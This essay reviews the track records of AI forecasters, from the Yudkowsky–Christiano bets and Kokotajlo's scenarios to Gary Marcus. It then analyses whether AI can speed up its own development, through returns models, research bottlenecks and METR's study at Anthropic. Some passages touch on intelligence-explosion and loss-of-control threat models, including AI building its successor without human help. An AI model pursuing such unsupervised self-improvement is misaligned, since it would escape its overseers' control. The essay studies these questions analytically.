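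Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. The winning models of 2025 missed the sixth problem, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), so this low number has held up. (A Google DeepMind system did solve problem 6 in 2024, but it took longer than contestants may, and Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem picked problem 3 that year.)

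Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for other questions to bet on, but couldn't find a clear disagreement that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that if Yudkowsky won, he could hardly collect until just before the world ended.

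### Dates he rejected and dates he gave

Yudkowsky dismissed Cotra's biological anchors in 2021, and in 2025 he accused Open Philanthropy of letting overly long timelines and overly low estimates of the danger determine its funding. People who had worked there replied that many staff expected AI sooner than Cotra's median, and that much of the money for AI safety went to work that would matter most if AI came soon. Outsiders can't easily check either account.

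Critics also asked what Yudkowsky had forecast himself. He replied that he had said nobody knew the date and that, if Cotra insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her date was too late. He came close to naming a date twice. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with Bryan Caplan, partly as a joke, that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing it start kindergarten, which one critic read as a median of late 2028 for the end of humanity.

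Admitting ignorance is better than giving a precise date based on bad premises. But a forecaster who says only "sooner than that" gets credit whenever opinion moves his way, and he has given no date that could turn out to be wrong. Christiano complained that someone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should show that another does better on the same questions.

### The Extropians

Yudkowsky belonged to the Extropians, a 1990s online group of technological optimists that also included Hanson, Drexler, Marvin Minsky and Nick Bostrom. They often reasoned as he did, inferring what people would soon build from what physics allows. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) reviews forecasts that seven of them, including Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, made in 1995. They gave dates for indefinite human lifespans and for machines that would eat asteroids and reproduce,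 neither of which exists three decades later.

Yet Tabarrok was surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI risk the Extropians had already covered by 1996. This fits the impression in *Futurism's Track Record* that futurists have been much better at judging what is feasible than when it will come, and poor at foreseeing its effects on society. That impression comes from reading history, not from counting forecasts. The Extropians' record can't confirm it, because their asteroid eaters are late and nobody has yet shown that they are feasible.

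### Kokotajlo's first scenario

Some forecasters write a story of the coming years instead of single predictions. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he had by then written another scenario with Kokotajlo.

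A reader who had no part in writing the scenario graded it more carefully. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) extracts 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and rates 19 as right, 9 as ambiguous or partly right and 7 as wrong. The share rated fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed some scores after comments from Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's.

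Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 and Isaac Asimov 0.82 on the same scale, where 0 is wrong and 2 is right, though the counts above imply 1.34 for Kokotajlo. The grader admits the comparison is hardly fair to Asimov, who was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

Some of Kokotajlo's correct predictions were precise. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which was close. He also expected developers in 2025 to lose interest in making models bigger and instead have them work for longer before answering, in what he called "bureaucracies". When Collier (2026) went through the scenario with him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said he had asked what the obvious next step would be with the technology of the time and had extrapolated the growth of models partly from Cotra's work. He added that he had been rather lucky with the exact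 years.

In the scenario, he wrongly predicted that AI propaganda and AI censorship would split the internet into separate systems for rival political camps by 2026. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He correctly forecast AI agents in 2025, but he thought developers would train language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, and they instead used programming, mathematics and web research.

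### Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), an outside evaluation, rated three of his main claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It rated AGI by 2027 as open, and his expectation that freely available models would fade as wrong. Readers of an earlier evaluation, Harris's *How did Leo do* (2026), disagreed about whether he was wrong on freely available models, and one commenter wrote that the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leaders.

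Grades like these can become outdated quickly. In the June scorecard, AI revenue was well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year, since even Harris's highest figure in March was $60 billion. By August, a Reuters source put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and the Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. These figures total more than $105 billion, so whether the sketch has now come true depends on whether the companies' revenues can be added together.

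In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they thought the figure was more like 75%.

The individual predictions behind the overall figure varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The scenario has a company reaching a $500 billion valuation in June, but OpenAI reached it in October 2025. The scenario also has scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the best model scored 74.5%.

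The score also depends on choices the graders made. They averaged the results by category, which gives a lower figure than the 75% from averaging the individual predictions. They preferred the category average because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative. Progress on time horizons was 66% as fast as on the graph they had published, but that graph contained an error. Measured against a central trajectory from their model, the pace was 104%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, the group explains that a very low score for how much AI speeds up AI research came mostly from a lower estimate of the speed-up at the start.

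The group also judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, though it acknowledged that some had already been true when it published them. It published its grading spreadsheet and reported a result that made its scenario look too fast, which makes the self-grading less suspect. The group had also never been confident of 2027. Its rough median for an AI that could do all of a top company's programming was 2028, and it moved that date later during 2025. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

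### Why predictions about 2025 were too high and too low

Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, collects AI predictions on the discussion site LessWrong every year and grades those that have come due. Most of the ones about 2025 overestimated AI:

| Prediction for 2025 | Taylor's grade |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | Mostly false |
| Victor Taelin: his company will have AI that proves theorems as well as he does | False |
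| Aidan McLau, 60%: an OpenAI model solves one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | False |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of the code within three to six months | False in the relevant sense |
| A poster on X: an AI agent called Manus replaces half of white-collar jobs | False |
| Another poster: AI scores 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test | False (37.2%) |
| Miles Brundage: AI becomes able to cause a disaster with hundreds of deaths or billions in damage | Likely false |
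| A third poster: a model as good as OpenAI's o3 runs in 256 GB of memory by September | False, but close |
| Jack Gallagher: developers mostly abandon Adam, a standard training algorithm | Partly correct |
| Gary Marcus: no system solves more than four of ten listed tasks | Correct |
| Taylor herself: AI probably still fails at certain simple word puzzles | False |

Eight of the eleven were too optimistic about AI, and only Taylor's own was too pessimistic. By contrast, forecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI's benchmark scores, and respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue.

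These findings are compatible, partly because of who chose to make a prediction. Suppose ten people expect AI to score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 on a test, and it scores 70. The median forecast, 55, is too low. But if only the three people with the highest forecasts post them, the public forecasts are 80, 90 and 100, all too high. Taylor warns of the same problem in her sample, because people who make notable predictions about next year tend to expect something impressive.

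A forecast that AI will or won't do something by a given date can be wrong in only one direction. Nine of Taylor's eleven are forecasts that it will, so they can err only by being too optimistic, whereas a tournament forecast of a score can be too high or too low. Several of her forecasters also predicted the end of office work or an intellect above any human's, which is much bolder than predicting a high test score. Someone could have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and still been right to dismiss the prediction about Manus.

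### Gary Marcus

The correct prediction in Taylor's list came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent public critic of language models. The ten tasks come from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. One of Taylor's readers thought the best model of late 2025 could probably do another of the tasks, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but Marcus would have been right even if it could.

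If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. The bet favours Brundage only if the chance of success is above 91%, so by accepting it Marcus showed only that he thought the chance was lower than that. Three of the tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Marcus wins if AI does the other seven tasks but none of these three.

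He has made other predictions with set dates that are still unresolved. In 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would master fewer than three of five tasks by 2029, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk never accepted. For 2026 he predicted that domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product".

Marcus has often been right about what new models would still get wrong. Before GPT-4's release, he predicted that it would invent facts and make silly mistakes, and it did. Like Caplan's bets, that was a safe prediction, and it didn't help anyone foresee how much more useful the model would be. His best-known claim, from the title of a March 2022 essay, was that deep learning "is hitting a wall". He says he meant lasting problems such as unreliability, while his critics point to what models have learned to do since. The claim had no measure or deadline, so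 the argument can go on indefinitely.

### A journalist changes his mind

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, and found them preoccupied with AI. In an article for Vox, he treated this as a distraction from global poverty. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, calls that judgement extremely obviously wrong.

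He explains that if the danger were real, he had expected computer scientists, banks and insurers to be preparing for it, and they weren't. He has since concluded that these groups are worse at prediction than he thought, or have little reason to try. He also disliked any argument that needed many steps of imagination. He still thinks such arguments are risky, and cites the Extropians as a case where they went badly wrong, but he writes that they worked "shockingly well" this time.

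He names people he met in 2015 who became influential, such as Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their success shows that they chose an important field, not that they could forecast it, and he might not have remembered them if they had failed. He also cites actual forecasts. He writes that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford were very accurate about 2025, except that they underestimated revenue. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews expected $650 to $700 billion.

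Matthews discloses that he now works for Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed. It has spent heavily on AI safety and employed Cotra when she wrote her report, so it benefits if people believe that this community saw AI coming. His admission is still useful evidence about his own mistake. He had dismissed the claim that AI might soon matter enormously, which is much weaker than a claim about the year or about extinction, and he doesn't say that the stronger claims have come true. His new rule, to trust the people who were right, would have given poor advice in 1995, because two of the AI people, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, were also Extropians.

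### How much a good record is worth

People become famous for forecasts that came true, so their records overstate their skill. Suppose that 1,000 people each make five bold yes-or-no forecasts, and that 990 of them are guessing while ten have real skill and are right 80% of the time. About 31 of the guessers will get all five right (990/2<sup>5</sup>), and so will about three of the skilled forecasters (10 × 0.8<sup>5</sup>). Only about one in ten of the people with perfect records is skilled, and the group's next forecasts will be right about 53% of the time.

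One remedy is to score only the forecasts people made after they became known. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario drew attention after much of it came true, whereas many people were watching *AI 2027* from the day it appeared. The later scenario is therefore the fairer test, and so far events have moved more slowly than it predicted. Another remedy is to choose forecasters without looking at their results. Dan Luu did this in *Futurist predictions* by taking names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, though this still leaves out forecasters who never became well known.

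Vague wording makes a forecast hard to grade, even for an honest grader. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026. By METR's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview, he was right if a model only has to succeed half the time, but not if it must succeed 80% of the time. Taylor's readers disagreed over whether Amodei's "90 percent of the code" meant all lines anywhere or only useful code. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's own merged code in May 2026, so even by that measure Amodei's forecast was at least eight months early.

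A few forecasters avoid these problems by publishing a full list in advance. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) also gives probabilities. For each of five subjects, it names one task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, we would expect AI to do four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. But even then, the chance of exactly that result is only 17% if the tasks are independent. Ten forecasts can therefore expose gross overconfidence, but can't distinguish a good forecaster from a very good one.

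## The forecast that AI will speed up its own development

*AI 2027* rests on the idea that progress would become far faster once AI did the research. I. J. Good set out this idea in 1965, in the essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). It came from theory, since nobody in the 1960s had a trend to extrapolate. It is the boldest first-principles forecast that has yet to be confirmed or refuted, though Good repeatedly moved his predicted dates later.

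### Good's argument and the premise it needs

Good's reasoning has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

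The third step is sound. People designed the first such machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on it, unless it is already about as good as a machine can be. But this supports only one improvement. For an explosion, the improved machine has to make another improvement at least as large, and so does its successor. The fourth step depends on the unsupported assumption that they will.

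Good's first three steps are compatible with both continued growth and a plateau. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10% better. If every later redesign also adds 10%, the machine is 117 times as good as the original after fifty redesigns. If each redesign instead adds half the gain of the one before (5%, then 2.5%, and so on), the machine levels off at about 21% better than the original.

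The forecast also depends on how long each improvement takes. Equal percentage gains at equal intervals produce exponential growth, which computing has had for decades. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if the percentage gains get larger or the intervals get shorter.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition as a reproduction number, which must exceed 1 for small improvements to compound from one generation to the next. This number corresponds to *k* in a nuclear chain reaction.

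### The returns model

Economists have a simple model for this. Let *A* be software efficiency, which doubles when the same computers can do twice as much AI work. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far yields *r* doublings of *A*. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling *A* also doubles the research done per month. The next doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the last, but the work goes twice as fast, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

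$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T_{\text{last}}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

This is below 1 when *r* is above 1, so progress accelerates. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before and progress fades. If the first doubling takes a year, the two cases soon look nothing like each other:

| Doubling of efficiency | Time if *r* = 2 | Time if *r* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
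| Second | 8.5 months | 2 years |
| Third | 6 months | 4 years |
| Fifth | 3 months | 16 years |
| Tenth | 16 days | 512 years |
| All ten together | 3.3 years | 1,023 years |

With *r* = 2, the times add up to about 41 months however many doublings are included, so the model predicts infinitely efficient software in three and a half years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes this literally. He shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, and that it could become infinite only if the time for one trip round the loop shrank towards zero. A training run can take three months or more, so Ord expects a period of accelerating progress to end when developers can't shorten the loop any further, though AI could improve enormously before then.

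He also points out that the model accounts for having more researchers but not for having smarter ones. It could therefore underestimate how much AI will speed up its own development, since a million mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

*What if automating AI R&amp;D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers into a slightly more detailed version of the model. The paper appeared on 28 September, and its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. It defines *r* = *λ*/*β*, where *λ* measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>. A study of three fields of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, with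 averages of *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With those averages, each doubling of *A* takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of today's progress then takes five weeks.

This example counts time only from the point when AI does all the research. Its *λ* of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, since it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Economists usually put *λ* at 1 or less, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months with a *λ* of 1 and nearly four years with a *λ* of 0.5. So even if we knew that *r* was above 1, we would not know how fast the explosion would be.

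The estimates of *r* are uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three fields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and the first two include values at which progress fades. The study measured research effort by counting published authors, using data from years when computing power was also growing fast. Some of the progress it attributes to researchers may therefore have come from the extra computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the true *r* lower. Improvements made after a model's main training, which most estimates leave out, would make it higher.

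### Experiments, people and other bottlenecks

AI research requires computing power as well as labour, because researchers test most of their ideas by training models. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

Suppose progress depends equally on labour and experiments, so that doubling both doubles the research done, but doubling only one multiplies it by √2, or about 1.41. If *r* = 1.4 and both AI labour and the computers used for experiments grow with *A*, each doubling of efficiency takes 18% less time than the last. If the computers stay fixed, each doubling takes 16% more time, so progress slows and there is no explosion. If thought can't replace experiments at all, extra AI labour adds nothing once the computers are fully used.

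Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, but this doesn't solve the problem if a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest models, because the same algorithms make those models effectively larger. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Engineers can already extrapolate from quite small training runs to large ones, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with Chinchilla, but some ideas work only at large scale.

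Work that AI can't do sets another limit. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, and it can't be done in parallel with the rest, research can't become more than ten times as fast even if AI does the other nine tenths instantly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a related way for an explosion to stall, which they call a growth spurt. For example, if some low-level code uses its chips at 50% of their capacity, AI might fix this within weeks and progress would look explosive, but the gain can't exceed a factor of two.

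### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued over the speed and route of such an explosion on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Both reasoned from general theory but reached very different forecasts.

Yudkowsky started from the idea of a mind that can rewrite its own design. He expected a single project's AI to become far more capable than anything else in the world within weeks or hours. Hanson started from economic history, in which farming and then industry had each made the world economy grow many times faster. He thought another such jump was plausible, after which the economy would double within weeks or months instead of about fifteen years. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, because firms trade and copy one another's ideas. He thought the most likely trigger was *emulations*, copies of particular human brains running on computers.

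| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does AI need most? | A few deep insights, not much computing | A great deal of accumulated knowledge | Enormous amounts of data and computing |
| What comes first? | AI that its makers designed from an understanding of intelligence | Brain emulations | Neural networks that nobody fully understands |
| How far ahead is the leader? | Far ahead of everyone | Not far | Several companies are within months of one another |
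| Where does the speed-up start? | Inside one AI project | Across the economy | AI companies report large effects, most other firms don't |
| How fast is it? | Weeks or hours | The economy doubles in weeks or months | Not yet tested |

Hanson did better on the first and third questions, though partly for the wrong reasons. He praised Cyc for recognising how much an AI has to know, but AI systems gained that knowledge from training on text rather than from hand-written rules like Cyc's. Yudkowsky did better on the fourth. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Neither man foresaw the route AI development would take. They disagreed mainly about what happens once AI can do its own research, so today's close race between companies doesn't yet refute Yudkowsky.

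### What the laboratories count

Most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from the companies that sell it.

| Measure | Measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI | Anthropic | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Research work that AI does with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
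| How often AI chooses a better next research step than people | Anthropic | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
| Share of research computing that goes to AI coding work | OpenAI | Grew 100-fold in six months, to July 2026 |
| Speed-up that staff report | Anthropic, among its own staff | About fourfold |
| Speed-up that technical workers report | METR, in a survey | 1.4-fold to twofold |

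None of these figures directly measures how fast AI is improving. OpenAI's figure measures how much computing its coding agents use, which may not reflect how much useful work they do. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude led. Self-reports are even less reliable. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced programmers could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved a great deal since then, but people may not have become better at judging its effect on their work.

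Writing code is also only part of research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet in September Anthropic said that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. One would expect this gap if writing code was never the slowest part of the work.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce could become. OpenAI can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, and in one set of tests AI models used about 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the result is off by a factor of ten either way. The calculation resembles Turing's estimate of how long his program would take to write. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate assumes that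 AI as good as a top researcher exists and needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop has reached the critical point for *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training computation stopped growing. In this loop, more research improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models do more research. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1.

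For the first link they use a value of 1, because algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. For the second they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research a fraction *x* more productive, the condition is

$$1 \times 6.5 \times x > 1, \qquad x > 0.15$$

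So a one-point improvement, such as the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. From then to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI now makes Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, as its staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9% (4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09). To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make engineers about ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

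This is the most useful published calculation on the question, but its result is uncertain. The 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve run up to tenfold a year, and using that instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%. The engineers' own figure would then mean that the acceleration has already begun. As with *k*, the question has to be settled by measurement because the inputs are too uncertain for a calculation to settle it.

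### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest thing to such a measurement appeared on 5 November 2026. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, four METR researchers concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI (they guessed perhaps 80% of the acceleration). They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. That range is wide enough to be compatible with what Anthropic said in September.

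Outsiders can't check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because publishing it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Critics also say that METR depends on Anthropic for access.

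Doubling the pace of progress also doesn't by itself amount to an explosion. If a new tool makes every researcher twice as productive and then stops improving, progress runs at twice the old speed but doesn't keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that fast progress can have other causes, and that a self-improvement loop can pass the critical point before anyone sees an acceleration.

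Even so, the report moved forecasts a lot. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave a 50% chance of a *superhuman AI researcher* before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the new update thought this was likely to happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They calculate that AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If one report can move a forecast by more than a year while its main evidence is missing, the earlier forecast can't have been very solid, and the new one may not be either.

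### Those who think it has begun and those who don't

In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading figures in the industry believed AI was beginning to speed up its own development. Some former doubters have also changed their views. Paul Christiano had long expected AI to take off gradually, but in September he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). These judgements aren't independent, because Mother Jones describes the people raising the alarm as a small world, and many of them were reacting to the same report.

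Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He complains that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, when the companies published their own figures. That is a fair complaint about forecasters, but it assumes the companies' figures were credible.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that forecasters have relied too heavily on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, and finds that it completes much shorter tasks there than METR's trend implies. At an 80% success rate, the length of the real tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew far more slowly from June to October than either that trend or *AI 2027* predicted. Naam has little comparable data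 from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so his findings don't directly conflict with METR's finding there. The two also concern different things, since a laboratory can speed up its research by having AI do many short tasks.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that general superintelligence would follow. He argues that a system gets good at solving problems only by encountering them, and that most problems are out in the world, where experience is slow and expensive to gain. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The narrow abilities could improve rapidly without the broad ones, in which case mathematics and code would advance dramatically while hospitals and building sites changed little.

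Some of the disagreement is only about what "recursive self-improvement" means. If it means that AI helps to build better AI, it began years ago, and nearly every technology helps to improve itself in that way. If it means self-sustaining acceleration, neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues thought in September that it had started, though both expected the gap to narrow.

### Observations that would settle it

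The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be algorithmic efficiency doubling faster each time while computing power and staff stay constant. Suppose the doubling time has just fallen from six months to three. If AI gave researchers a one-off boost, the next four doublings take three months each, or a year. If the first takes three months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, as in Chan and colleagues' example, all four take about eight months. Since nobody can date a doubling to within a few weeks, an outside observer would probably need most of that year to tell the two cases apart.

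Computing and staff change over time, which makes the test harder. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, how quickly their algorithms improve, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A company could also give randomly chosen teams extra computing or AI labour. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If most said that extra researchers would hardly help without extra computing, that would be good evidence that computing is a bottleneck.

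Several forecasts that AI will speed up its own development specify dates. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be harder to score, because no company is likely to dismiss its human researchers just to test whether AI can replace them.
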